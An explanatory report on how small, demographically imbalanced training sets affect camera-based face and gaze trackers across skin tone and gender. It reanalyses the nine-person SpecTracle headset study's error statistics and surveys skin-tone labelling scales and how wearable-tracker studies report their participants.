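# Demographic imbalance in small training sets for camera-based face tracking: effects across skin tone and gender

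## How cameras track and recognise faces, and how error is compared between groups

Camera-based face tracking software follows the position and movement of a face, its features or its gaze in video. Phone apps use it to fit a mask to a moving head, headsets use it to animate an avatar, and driver-monitoring systems in cars use it to estimate where the driver is looking. Face tracking doesn't require identifying the person, unlike face recognition, which determines whether two images show the same person or whose face an image shows.

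Developers build both kinds of system by training neural networks on images of faces. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. The people in the images often differ from the people who use the system. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) tabulated eight well-known face datasets and found that in six of them, more than 80 per cent of the faces were lighter-skinned. One of the six, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was also 77 per cent male. A group is under-represented when its share of the people in the training data is well below its share of the system's users. Small datasets are especially prone to this. In a dataset of nine people, replacing one person with someone from another group changes each group's share by about eleven percentage points.

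### From a video frame to a facial movement

A tracker first uses a face detector, which returns a rectangle around each face in the frame. Gurkan and Suchow (2021), in *Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection*, give the usual rule that a rectangle counts as correct if the area it shares with a hand-drawn one is more than half of the total area the two cover together. The rule is lenient because people disagree about where a face ends. On a set of deliberately unusual faces, the overlap between individual annotators and their consensus averaged 0.82.

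Missing a face is a more serious error than drawing an inaccurate bounding box around it, because the software can't place landmarks on a face it hasn't detected. Landmark error is then averaged only over the detected faces, so the people whom a detector misses can drop out of the statistics entirely. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, warn of the same effect in software that labels skin tone, which also has to find the face first.

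Next the tracker locates landmarks, which are defined points on the face such as the corners of the mouth. *Real-time Facial Surface Geometry from Monocular Video on Mobile GPUs* (Kartynnik, Ablavatski and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Google tracker does this. The detector supplies a rectangle around the face and a few coarse points, including the eye centres and the tip of the nose. The software rotates the picture until the eyes are level, crops the face and resizes the crop to 256 by 256 pixels. A second network then places 468 points on the crop, forming a mesh over the whole face, and estimates the probability that the crop contains a face. In video, the tracker reuses the position from the previous frame and runs the detector again only when that probability drops too low.

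Many applications use facial movements rather than landmark points. They represent these movements with blend shapes, numbers from 0 to 1 that each measure how far one movement is activated. For example, a jaw-opening value of 0 means the jaw is closed, and 1 means it is fully open. A few dozen of these values describe an expression that any avatar can copy. *Blendshapes GHUM* (2023) presents a method that computes them from the landmarks in a single camera image. *SpecTracle* (Xuan, Viswanath and colleagues, 2023) presents a headset tracker that skips the landmarks and was trained on nine people.

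Gaze trackers estimate the direction a person is looking, usually as a horizontal and a vertical angle. Some fit a geometric model of the eyeball, which requires special hardware such as infrared cameras and calibration for each user. Appearance-based trackers, which are more common today, use a network to predict the two angles directly from an ordinary image of the face or eyes. The network learns what eyes look like only from its training images, so it matters whose eyes they show. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan, 2026) examines trackers of this kind.

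### How recognition differs

A recognition system also finds and aligns the face. *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) describes the standard steps that follow. A network turns the image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training moves the embeddings of two pictures of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. To compare two images, the software computes a similarity score from their embeddings, typically between 0 and 1, and counts them as a match if the score is above a threshold.

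A false match occurs when a face recognition system treats images of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to match two images of the same person. Raising the similarity threshold for a match makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

The same threshold can produce different error rates for different groups. Suppose a network was trained on few older faces and separates them poorly, so that two older strangers tend to get a higher similarity score than two younger ones. The same threshold will then produce more false matches among older people. A comparison between groups therefore needs both the false match rate and the false non-match rate at a stated threshold, because a group can do worse on one and better on the other. Kotwal and Marcel cite work in which African-American faces had more false matches and Caucasian faces had more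 false non-matches.

### People and frames

A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 18,000 images of one person in ten minutes, so a dataset can have many images but few people. SpecTracle, for example, used 172,000 samples from nine people. The larger gaze dataset Gaze360 also has many images per person, with almost 198,000 images of at most 715 people, according to Akgül and colleagues.

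The number of people in a dataset is a better guide than the number of frames to how a system will perform on a new user. Frames of one person vary in expression, head pose and perhaps lighting, but they all show the same skin, eyelids and facial proportions. A network can even learn to recognise the participants and recall the right answer for each, which lowers its error on them but doesn't help with new people.

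In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) measured how much test scores can rise when the same people appear in both the training and test images. They used 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people and trained a network to sort the faces into ten skin tones, a task where random guessing scores 0.10. When they split the photographs at random, so that the same person could appear in both sets, the network scored 0.905 on the test images but 0.356 on people kept out of training. A second network, trained and tested on different people from the start, scored 0.449 on its test set. The task was classification, not tracking, but the problem is not specific to skin tone.

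To deal with small datasets, researchers use held-out-person testing, in which they train a model on all participants but one, test it on that one, and repeat the procedure for each participant. The gaze study *MPIIGaze* (2017) uses this method. It tests a user-independent model, meaning one that runs on people whose data was not used in training.

Held-out-person testing has limits when there are few participants. It estimates the error for new people who resemble those already recruited. It also puts minorities in the sample at a disadvantage. If a study has two women among eight participants, each woman is tested on a model whose training data included one other woman, while each man is tested on a model whose training data included five other men. That difference may cause part of any gap in error between the groups, which is informative about imbalance but makes the measurement noisy.

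Per-user calibration adjusts the model with a short recording of the person who will use it. *Offset Calibration for Appearance-Based Gaze Estimation via Gaze Decomposition* (2019) reports that a user-independent gaze model has a bias that differs from person to person but stays nearly constant for any one person wherever they look. The software can therefore estimate the bias from a few pictures of the user looking at known points and subtract it. In an earlier system that the same paper describes, calibration on 13 points cut the error by about 20 per cent, but calibration on only four of them increased it, most likely because the adjustment fitted the peculiarities of those few images.

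### Units of error

The difference between predicted and true values is a poor measure of error for blend shapes, because most of them sit near 0 at any moment and a model that always outputs 0 would look accurate. Xuan and colleagues instead animate a 3D face with the true values and again with the predicted ones, and measure the distance between the two versions at 13 chosen points. They report the result in millimetres, using the average distance between people's inner eye corners to set the scale, so the measurements refer to a standard face and not to the user's own.

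Landmark error is first measured in pixels, which depend on how close the person is to the camera, so researchers divide it by the size of the face. They usually use the distance between the pupils, according to the survey *Facial Landmark Detection* (2018), but some use the outer eye corners or the face rectangle, and errors calculated in different ways are not comparable. When a head turns, the eyes move closer together in the picture, and the same pixel error becomes a larger percentage. Kartynnik and colleagues avoid this by using the eye distance in three dimensions. Their tracker's error was 3.96 per cent, or about 2.5 mm on an adult whose eyes are 63 mm apart. Eleven trained annotators who marked the same 58 images differed from one another by 2.56 per cent, which is roughly the lowest error a tracker can usefully reach.

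Gaze error is the angle between the true and predicted directions. If both directions are written as vectors of length 1, the error is the arccosine of their dot product. For a person 60 cm from a screen, an error of one degree shifts the predicted point by about a centimetre. A no-skill baseline that ignores the image and always outputs the average direction had an error of 13.9 degrees on the *MPIIGaze* data.

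### Averages and gaps

The error gap is the difference in average error between two groups, in the units of the task. An overall average can hide this gap because it mostly reflects the largest group in the test. The invented figures below are for two trackers tested on the same 100 people.

| | Tracker A | Tracker B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 lighter-skinned people | 1.5 mm | 1.8 mm |
| 10 darker-skinned people | 3.3 mm | 1.8 mm |
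| Average over all 100 | 1.68 mm | 1.80 mm |
| Error gap | 1.8 mm | 0 mm |

On the average alone, tracker A wins. It is also more than twice as inaccurate for darker-skinned people as for lighter-skinned ones.

The measured gap between groups can be unreliable when a group is small. In a group of three, one person whose error happens to be 3 mm higher raises the average by 1 mm. Using more frames of the same people does not solve this, because those frames are nearly repeats of one another. If a significance test treats them as independent, small differences will come out as significant even when they come from only a few people. Akgül and colleagues, for instance, run their significance tests on errors for single frames.

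### Recording skin tone

To compute a gap, somebody has to decide who belongs to which group. For skin tone, no method has general acceptance.

The Fitzpatrick scale, the most familiar scale for classifying skin, runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to help set doses of ultraviolet treatment for white patients. It originally had four types, and he added two for darker skin in 1988. A person's type is based on questions about burning and tanning, so it describes how skin reacts to sun and only indirectly its colour.

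Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, tested how closely Fitzpatrick type tracks skin lightness in 345 people who described themselves as Black or White. They measured lightness on each cheekbone with a colour meter and asked participants for their Fitzpatrick type. The type accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in lightness, whereas the two race categories alone accounted for 72 per cent. Within each race group, type was only weakly related to lightness. Computer-vision researchers usually have raters guess the type from a photograph instead of asking the Fitzpatrick questions, and Howard and colleagues argue that the result is not a Fitzpatrick type.

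Other evidence gives more support to self-reported skin type. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, found that it correlated strongly (absolute value 0.88) with readings from one colour meter in 52 people. They deliberately recruited very light- and very dark-skinned participants, which tends to strengthen a correlation. Splitting people into types I–III and IV–VI probably separates most light-skinned people from most dark-skinned ones, but a difference between type III and type IV means much less.

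The Monk scale, developed by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk in collaboration with Google, divides visible skin colour into ten steps, and raters match a face to one of ten swatches. Schumann and colleagues tested it by having annotators in five countries rate photographs of 19 people in good and bad light. The median rating across all five countries fell within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the 19. Ratings still varied with the annotators' location. Professional photographers in India tended to place one of the people photographed at steps 3 to 5, while photographers in the United States placed the same person at 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings for a difficult image, two from each of five regions.

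Neighbouring steps on a skin tone scale are hard to tell apart. Matias and colleagues found that annotators chose the same step only 38.8 per cent of the time, but came within one step 88 per cent of the time. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the scales with a colour meter on 64 patients and found Monk slightly better than Fitzpatrick, although the measured colours of Monk's steps still overlapped heavily. The swatches are also hard to tie to a measurement because their reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting, according to *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026).

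Software can avoid raters by reading colour from the pixels. The usual formula is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, b* is the balance of yellow against blue, and a larger angle means lighter skin. The formula leaves out redness. A bigger problem is that a pixel's value depends on the lighting as well as the skin. In photographs that Howard and colleagues took with various cameras in one test facility, the lightness of one person's face varied by 38 or 39 units on average from picture to picture, about three times the 13-unit difference between the averages of the Black and White groups. With one camera and a correction for a plain grey background, the readings agreed well with the meter's (a correlation of 0.92).

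Bad lighting harms some readings more than others. *True to Tone?* (2026), a study of how well skin colour is preserved from photograph to virtual human, compares three lighting set-ups. The error in the angle hardly changed between set-ups for the two lightest classes of skin, but the median error for the darkest class rose from about 11 to about 54.

Even meter readings are uncertain. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the same foreheads with two handheld devices. The devices ranked people in much the same order, but one gave angles about 36 degrees lower on average. That device put one participant who reported type I skin in the range for type VI.

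Poor measurement of skin tone can also lead researchers to the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues simulated recognition scores that depended on age, gender and measured lightness, but not on race, then used a statistical procedure to select the factors that explained the scores. The procedure selected lightness in 97 per cent of runs and race in 17 per cent when it used the meter's readings. When it used lightness from loosely controlled photographs, it selected race in almost every run and lightness in only 29 per cent.

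### Race and gender labels

Many studies record race instead of skin tone, and software often guesses the label. Akgül and colleagues ran a program called FairFace on faces from two gaze datasets to label each one Caucasian, Asian or Afro-American, and had a person correct the apparent mistakes. The label "Asian" alone covers most of the range of skin tones, and race groups can also differ in eyelid shape, in hair, and in where they were photographed and with what camera. A gap in error between race groups therefore shows who gets worse service, but not that skin tone is the reason. The words "darker" and "lighter" are also unreliable, since Merler and colleagues note that they mean different things in different datasets.

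Most studies record gender as one of two categories, which a person or a program judges from appearance. The results don't show people who fit neither category, and some other people are put in the wrong one. These mistakes may be more common in some groups. Merler and colleagues cite evidence that gender-guessing software does worse on dark-skinned women than on white men. Putting people in the wrong group usually makes a real gap in error look smaller.

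It is better to ask people for their own demographic details. For the dataset in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, participants reported their ancestry, their pronouns, their natural skin tone and their skin tone on the day of the photograph. They chose each skin tone from six colour swatches, which are still named after the Fitzpatrick types.

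## A face tracker trained on nine people: SpecTracle

SpecTracle is a face tracker for augmented-reality headsets, which overlay computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room. Xuan and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, built it so that people in different places could talk through avatars that copy their expressions. They trained it on nine people; six were men and six had lighter skin. They listed this imbalance as a limitation but did not report errors by skin tone or gender. Their figures are detailed enough, however, to calculate how large an error gap would have to be for a study of nine people to detect it.

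### The cameras and the network

Earlier headset trackers that followed a full range of expressions had cameras nine or ten centimetres in front of the face. Xuan and colleagues wanted a design that people could wear while walking around and doing other things. They clipped two colour cameras with 220-degree fisheye lenses to the sides of a Microsoft HoloLens, level with the visor and about 2.5 cm from the face. From there each camera captures half of the face almost in profile, so the software has to infer the shape of the front of the mouth.

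The software converts each picture directly into blend shapes, using the 52 that Apple defined for ARKit, its toolkit for augmented-reality apps. Eighteen describe the left side of the face, 18 the right, and 16 the centre, including the jaw. The network takes a picture from one camera and outputs 34 numbers, 18 for the side that camera films and 16 for the centre. The software mirrors the left camera's pictures so that every face points the same way, runs the network on both pictures and averages the two sets of centre values.

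Nine people are too few to train a large network from scratch. The researchers started with VGG19, a network already trained to classify objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs the 34 values and retrained the whole network on their own recordings. Retraining only part of it gave worse results.

Because most blend shapes sit near 0, training with an ordinary measure of error taught the network to output 0 for everything. The researchers therefore weighted each mistake by the reference value, meaning the value they treated as correct:

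loss = |prediction − reference| × 50^reference

A mistake has a weight of 1 when the reference value is 0, about 7 when it is 0.5, and 50 when it is 1, so the network cannot score well by ignoring rare movements.

The reference values came from an iPhone X, which each participant held in front of their face while wearing the headset. Participants walked slowly around an area of about 46 square metres and performed a set of expressions in random order, in five two-minute rounds indoors and five outdoors. The nine people produced 180 minutes of video at about eight frames a second, or roughly 86,000 pairs of left and right images. Counting the images in each pair separately gives the 172,000 samples that Xuan and colleagues report, about 19,000 per person.

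The network probably relies partly on colour. It sometimes confused a shrug of the lower lip with a protruding tongue, because the inner lip and the tongue have a similar colour and shape from the side. Xuan and colleagues also expected problems in dim rooms or where a face blends into the background, and suggested using infrared cameras to address them. The contrast between a face and its background depends on skin tone as well as lighting, so this is one way an error gap between skin tones could arise. The only evidence they give is mildly reassuring, since the tracker did no worse on participants in tank tops, which left a shoulder of similar colour visible behind the chin.

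### Nine people, tested one at a time

The COVID-19 pandemic limited recruitment. Of the nine participants, six had Fitzpatrick types I to III (four men and two women) and three had types IV to VI (two men and one woman). Types IV to VI range from light brown to the darkest skin, and Xuan and colleagues don't give the three people's individual types, so the sample may have included nobody with type VI skin.

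SpecTracle used held-out-person testing, so each participant's error came from a network trained on the other eight. The mix of people in the training data therefore changed with each test. The table shows how many of the eight training participants shared a characteristic with the person being tested.

| Test person | Participants of this kind | Same skin-tone group in training | Same gender in training | Same on both in training |
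|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned man | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Lighter-skinned woman | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Darker-skinned man | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Darker-skinned woman | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the researchers tested the one darker-skinned woman, the training data included no darker-skinned women. Her result is the study's only measurement of how the tracker performs on a group missing from training. Her error might be high because of that absence, because her headset sat a little crooked, or because she moves her eyebrows in an unusual way, and one person's data isn't enough to tell which. Her result also makes up only a ninth of the average.

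Xuan and colleagues noticed that people of the same ethnicity looked so alike in the side view that they had trouble telling whether two pictures showed the same person, even when one was a man and the other a woman. They suspected that this resemblance had helped the held-out results, since a "new" person might look much like someone in the training data. They also warned that the tracker might be less reliable for people whose facial features the training data lacked. They tested neither idea. If they are right, the number of people in training from the same skin-tone group matters more than the number of the same gender. Each darker-skinned participant had two people from the same skin-tone group in training, while each lighter-skinned participant had five. Skin type is only a rough stand-in for ethnicity, though, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

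### Errors before and after calibration

The errors below are distances in millimetres on a standard 3D face, averaged over six points around the eyes and seven around the mouth.

| | Eye region | Mouth region | All 13 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-independent model | 1.29 | 2.52 | 1.95 ± 0.15 |
| After calibration, tested in another place | 0.97 | 2.00 | 1.52 ± 0.11 |
| After calibration, tested in the same place | 0.87 | 1.79 | 1.37 ± 0.07 |

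To calibrate the tracker, the researchers trained the user-independent model further on a small amount of data from the test person, mixed with an equal amount from the other eight. This took about 30 seconds on a desktop graphics card. "Another place" means that they calibrated the model on an indoor recording and tested it outdoors, or the reverse. That is closer to real use, since most people would calibrate a headset once and then wear it elsewhere.

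Xuan and colleagues report an improvement of 42.3 per cent, which they calculate by dividing the old error by the new one (1.95 / 1.37 = 1.423). The error fell by 0.58 mm, or about 30 per cent. The 28.3 per cent they report for another place comes from the same calculation (1.95 / 1.52 = 1.283), and the error there fell by 22 per cent. Their discussion section gives different errors, 1.37 mm for another place and 1.17 mm for the same place. These are inconsistent with the reported percentages, which match only the errors in the results section.

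Xuan and colleagues say that calibration takes about 11 seconds, because accuracy improved little with more data. But those 11 seconds were a random sample of about a tenth of the frames in a two-minute clip, so they came from throughout the sequence of expressions. Someone who recorded for only 11 seconds would have time for far fewer expressions, and calibration might improve accuracy less.

Calibration helped some parts of the face much more than others. Xuan and colleagues also measured how closely each predicted blend shape rose and fell with the iPhone's value, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. The eyebrows were the weakest region, at 0.50 before calibration. After calibration, they reached 0.74 in the place where it was done but only 0.57 in another. Some of what the network learned in calibration was therefore specific to the recording conditions, perhaps the light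 or how the headset sat that day.

Movement also affected accuracy. In a small extra test with three people who sat still, the average error was as low as 0.76 mm. Walking made the predictions jitter, which the researchers thought might be due to shifting shadows on the face.

### What "no significant difference" can rule out

Xuan and colleagues report no significant difference in performance across subjects, and say that a more diverse dataset could still improve their results. They don't describe a test comparing lighter-skinned with darker-skinned participants, or women with men, but the published averages are enough to work out what such a test could have found.

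The 0.15 in "1.95 ± 0.15" could be a standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another. It could also be a standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. Xuan and colleagues don't specify which in the results section, but they report p-values of 0.02 for the improvement in another place and 0.25 for the difference between the two places. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

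An ordinary t-test (a standard comparison of two averages) gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.27 if the ± figures are standard errors, and less than 0.001 and about 0.003 if they are standard deviations. The standard-error reading fits far better, and the shaded band on the researchers' graph of calibration data is also a standard error.

On that reading, the standard deviation between people is 0.15 × √9 = 0.45 mm. For a comparison of six people with three, the standard error of the gap is:

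0.45 × √(1/6 + 1/3) ≈ 0.32 mm

With nine people, a gap has to be about 0.75 mm, or 2.36 times its standard error, to reach significance. That is nearly 40 per cent of the average error of 1.95 mm and more than the 0.58 mm improvement from calibration. The same threshold applies to gender, since the study also had six men and three women.

The calculation uses 0.45 mm as the spread within each group. If an error gap between groups caused part of that spread, the spread within each group would be smaller, and the threshold could be as low as about 0.6 mm, which is still 30 per cent of the average error.

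Reaching the threshold also depends partly on chance, because the measured gap in any one study differs from the true one. A study of this size would find a true gap of 0.75 mm significant only about half the time, and a true gap of 0.58 mm about a third of the time. The true gap would have to be about 1 mm for an 80 per cent chance of detection. Having the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 mm, which is 15 per cent of the average error, would require nearly 40 people in each group.

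The threshold is even higher for the darker-skinned woman alone. Her error would have to exceed the other eight participants' average by about 1.1 mm to stand out from ordinary variation between people.

The results do set an upper limit on the gap. When nine people split six to three, the two group averages can differ by at most twice the standard deviation of all nine people's errors, and only if everyone within a group has the same error. For the user-independent model, the limit is 0.9 mm. Calibration in another place reduces the standard deviation to about 0.33 mm and the limit to about 0.66 mm. Calibration in the same place reduces them to 0.21 mm and 0.42 mm. Calibration made the nine people's errors more alike, but that doesn't show which of them it helped most.

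So SpecTracle's results are compatible with equal accuracy for everyone, but also with an error a third higher for darker-skinned users than for lighter-skinned ones. Xuan and colleagues could have narrowed this range a little by publishing each of the nine people's errors with their gender and skin type, though the estimate would still have been rough.

### Reference values from another face tracker

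All of these errors measure how far SpecTracle's output is from an iPhone's, not from the participant's real face. The iPhone labels every frame automatically, whereas a person would need years to label 172,000 pictures by hand. But the measured errors leave out any mistake that both trackers make.

Suppose a participant opens their jaw halfway, a true value of 0.5, but the iPhone consistently reports 0.3 for people with that kind of face. A network trained on the iPhone's values will tend to output 0.3 as well. The measured error is then zero, although the avatar's mouth is visibly less open than the person's. If the iPhone underestimates movement more for one group than another, the headset tracker can inherit that gap without it showing in the results. Conversely, if the iPhone's values jitter more for one group, the jitter adds to that group's measured error even where the headset tracker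 did well.

Per-user calibration makes the problem worse, because the model learns from the iPhone's values for that user. Part of the fall from 1.95 to 1.37 mm may come from the network learning to reproduce the iPhone's errors for each person.

Missing data can also hide differences. Xuan and colleagues discarded the frames in which the iPhone failed to detect a face, attributing the failures to participants moving out of the camera's view. If the phone also missed some kinds of face more often than others, those frames would have been discarded too.

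*Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices* (Aldenhoven, Nissen and colleagues, 2026) helps show how good the iPhone is as a reference. The researchers recorded the same 52 blend shapes from 31 adults on a newer iPhone, asking each person to make 36 facial movements as strongly as possible. Some values, such as those for blinking and sticking out the tongue, came close to 1. The value for moving the jaw to the left never went above 0.45 in anyone, and 17 of the 52 blend shapes averaged less than 0.25. Either people find those movements difficult or the phone underestimates them, and the recordings can't show which. The participants were predominantly Caucasian, with two of Arab descent and one of Asian descent, so the recordings reveal little about differences between groups.

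Nissen, Hübner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Preventing Gaps in Health Care Systems through Smartphone Use*, compared the phone with a more reliable reference. They mounted an iPhone X, the model used in the SpecTracle study, on an industrial robot arm and moved it to known positions around a rubber head. The phone's estimate of its distance from the eyes was wrong by between 0.88 and 9.07 per cent, depending on the position. The study tested distance, not expression, and included only two human participants. *Eye and Head Movement Recordings Using Smartphones for Telemedicine Applications* warns that the quality of eye-tracking data may differ between people of different races and ethnicities, and calls for larger and more varied studies of this. It adds that how ARKit quantifies eye and head movements remains largely unknown. The study did not test ARKit's facial values.

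None of these three studies measures whether the iPhone's blend shapes are equally accurate for lighter and darker skin. Skin tone could affect their accuracy because the phone combines a depth sensor with an ordinary colour picture.

Networks have inherited such errors in practice. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *REFA* a face tracker that Meta developed for virtual-reality headsets, with five infrared cameras inside the headset. They collected recordings from 18,000 people, 2,000 times as many as in the SpecTracle study, and generated the blend-shape labels with software. The first network they trained on these labels produced muted expressions. When a user raised their eyebrows fully, the avatar's barely moved.

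Zhang and colleagues found the fault by asking artists and experts in facial movement which blend shapes should be active at the peak of each expression, then measuring how often they were active enough. Comparing the network with its own labels would have missed the fault, because the labels were muted too. The automatic labels scored 0.392 and the first network scored 0.403, so the network had reproduced the weakness of its labels almost exactly. The researchers then retrained repeatedly, labelling each round with the combined output of several good networks and drawing on the artists' definitions. The final network scored 0.700, although it became worse at keeping a neutral face neutral. A small study could use a similar check by asking participants for a full smile or a wide-open mouth and counting how often the tracker registers it in each group.

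True values are easier to get for gaze tracking, because a researcher can put a dot on a screen and know where the participant should be looking. *GazeTrak* (2024) presents glasses that track gaze with sound. The researchers trained the system once on the known positions of dots and once on the readings of a commercial eye tracker, and the average error was 4.9 degrees both times. The commercial tracker had an average error of 1.9 degrees. Facial expressions have no equivalent of the dot, because researchers have no way to know the true value of an expression such as a half-smile.

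### How other wearable trackers describe their participants

SpecTracle's sample is small, which is normal for its field, and the paper describes its sample better than most papers do. Research groups usually build one or two prototypes, bring students or colleagues into a laboratory and record each person for up to about an hour.

Several recent wearable trackers do without cameras. *EyeEcho* (2024) bounces inaudible sound off the cheeks to estimate the same 52 blend shapes, again with an iPhone as the reference. *IMUFace* (2025) reconstructs facial movement using motion sensors in earphones. *VergeIO* (2025) uses electrodes on glasses to detect the eyes turning inwards or outwards as the wearer looks at nearer or farther objects. Gao, Kiprijanovska and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Label-Efficient Facial Expression Recognition using Smart Glasses*, recognise expressions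 with optical sensors that measure skin movement from a few millimetres away. The table gives what each group reported about its participants.

| Study | Sensor | People | Women | Skin tone or ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | Colour cameras | 9 | 3 | Fitzpatrick I–III or IV–VI |
| *EyeEcho* | Sound | 12 | 3 | Not given |
| *GazeTrak* | Sound | 20 | 10 | Not given |
| *IMUFace* | Motion sensors | 12 | 3 | Not given |
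| *VergeIO* | Electrodes | 20 | 8 | Not given |
| Gao and colleagues | Optical sensors | 75 | Not given | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | Infrared cameras | 18,000 | Not given | "Diverse", no breakdown |

Skin tone probably matters less to a device that uses sound, motion or electrodes than to one that uses a colour camera. Head and face shape still matter, and they vary with gender and ancestry. In *GazeTrak*, the average error was 11.3 degrees for a person who had supplied no data and 6.7 degrees once that person had supplied about six minutes of data. The researchers attributed the difference to the shapes of people's heads, faces and eyes, and thought they might need many more participants from more varied backgrounds. In *EyeEcho*, the average error per blend shape, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, also fell, from 49.0 for a person not in the training data to 25.7 after the model had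 trained on about four minutes of that person's data. A model trained on those four minutes alone reached 29.7, so data from the other 11 people helped only a little. Training on those 11 people, all between 18 and 25 and at most nine of them men, evidently did not teach the network enough about other faces.

*VergeIO*, the study in the table with errors by group, reports an average accuracy of 81.6 per cent for the eight women and 83.5 per cent for the 12 men on a task with six eye gestures. The standard deviations were 4.7 and 4.0 points, which gives the difference a standard error of about 2 points. That is about as large as the difference itself, so chance could easily have produced it. Accuracy was lower for the two people with age-related long-sightedness than for the four with normal vision (77.9 against 82.9 per cent), but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

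Larger samples don't necessarily come with better reporting. Gao and colleagues had 75 participants, more than eight times as many as Xuan and colleagues, and call for evaluation across demographic and cultural groups, but they don't give their own participants' gender or skin tone. Zhang and colleagues had enough people to measure an error gap of almost any size. They calculated a score for each person and used the scores to find people for whom the tracker worked badly, so they would only have needed demographic labels to compare groups, but they report only overall averages. They mention that the cameras can work poorly when facial hair hides the lips, which would mostly affect men.

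Vague descriptions of participants are nearly as unhelpful as missing ones. *GlassTENG* (2026), a study of glasses that detect chewing, talking and eyebrow movements, describes its 20 participants as coming from "diverse racial and ethnic backgrounds" and gives exact numbers only for gender and for whether people normally wear glasses. The group could have included one Black participant or ten.

More exact reporting takes little effort. *earEOG via Periauricular Electrodes to Facilitate Eye Tracking* (2025), a study of headphones that track the eyes, reports the ancestry of its 16 participants (12 European, three Asian and one Latin American), their beards, their hair length and the distance between their eyes. *SurgGaze* (2026), a study of wearable eye trackers for operating theatres, has a table listing the gender and ethnicity of each of its 22 participants. A list by person is more useful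 than separate totals because it shows how these traits combine. A study that reports only totals of three women and three darker-skinned people could have included anywhere from zero to three darker-skinned women.

*The State of Algorithmic Fairness in Mobile Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) suggests that the field could require researchers to report participants' sensitive attributes, such as gender or race. A study of nine people would still be inconclusive, but later researchers could combine small studies if these also published each person's error and measured it in the same way. In the calculation above, detecting a gap of 0.3 mm took nearly 40 people per group, which is out of reach for most single laboratories but not for ten working together. However, in a group of nine people from one campus, publishing a row that reads "woman, type V" may identify somebody. Researchers can address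 this by asking for consent beforehand, or by reporting the average and spread for each group where the groups are large enough.

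## Small sets of facial expressions: more people, more frames or a different mix

A team with time for a few more hours of recording can bring in new people, film its existing participants for longer, or look for people from groups that its dataset lacks. Xuan and colleagues had about 19,000 pictures of each person but only nine people. Researchers who study facial expressions have deliberately varied the number of people, the number of frames and the mix of groups, so the effects of each can be compared.

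Much of this work involves detecting action units, the numbered facial movements of the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which psychologists use to describe expressions. Action unit 1 raises the inner eyebrows, and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile. Action units resemble blend shapes, but most software only decides whether each one is present or absent. Trained coders provide the correct answers by labeling the video by hand. According to *Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022), fully coding one minute of video can take up to 30 minutes. Every extra frame therefore takes far longer to label than to record.

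### More people or more frames

In *How much training data for facial action unit detection?*, Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers on parts of a set of more than 350,000 expert-coded frames of 80 people. They varied the number of people from 8 to 64 and the number of frames per person from 450 to 3,600, or 15 seconds to two minutes of video at 30 frames a second.

They tried two kinds of input, appearance features and shape features. Appearance features describe the pattern of light and dark edges in small patches of the picture, after software has warped every face to a standard shape. Shape features are the positions of 66 facial landmarks.

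With appearance features, accuracy improved steadily as the number of people rose from 8 to 64, regardless of how many frames each person supplied. The best results came from large numbers of people with as few as 450 frames each. A set of 64 people with 450 frames each produced a better classifier than a set of 8 people with 3,600 frames each, although both sets contain 28,800 frames and take the same effort to label. With shape features, adding people or frames gave mixed results.

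A likely reason for the difference is that appearance features contain much more detail, including wrinkles, skin texture and eyebrows, and a classifier needs many faces to learn which details go with a movement and which belong to one person. Trackers that work directly from pixels, such as SpecTracle, are closer to the appearance case. Software that calculates blend shapes from landmarks is closer to the shape case, although the network that finds the landmarks also has to learn from faces.

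The 2015 classifiers were support vector machines, which are simpler than today's deep networks, and they learned from at most 64 people. The car and eye-tracking company Smart Eye later repeated the comparison with a neural network on about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching advertisements. In *Which CNNs and Training Settings to Choose for Action Unit Detection?*, Bishay, Ghoneim and colleagues first kept all the people and varied the share of their frames from 20 to 100 per cent, which hardly changed accuracy. They then kept the total number of frames fixed and varied the number of people, taking fewer frames from each as the number rose. Accuracy improved with more people.

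In a companion paper, *Choose Settings Carefully*, the same researchers (Bishay, Ghoneim and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly the benefit shrinks. They trained the network on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of about 40,000 training videos, and its accuracy was 67.1, 72.2, 74.8, 75.9 and 76.3 per cent. Random guessing would score 50. The first doubling, from about 8,000 videos to 16,000, raised accuracy by about five points, while the last 8,000 videos added less than half a point.

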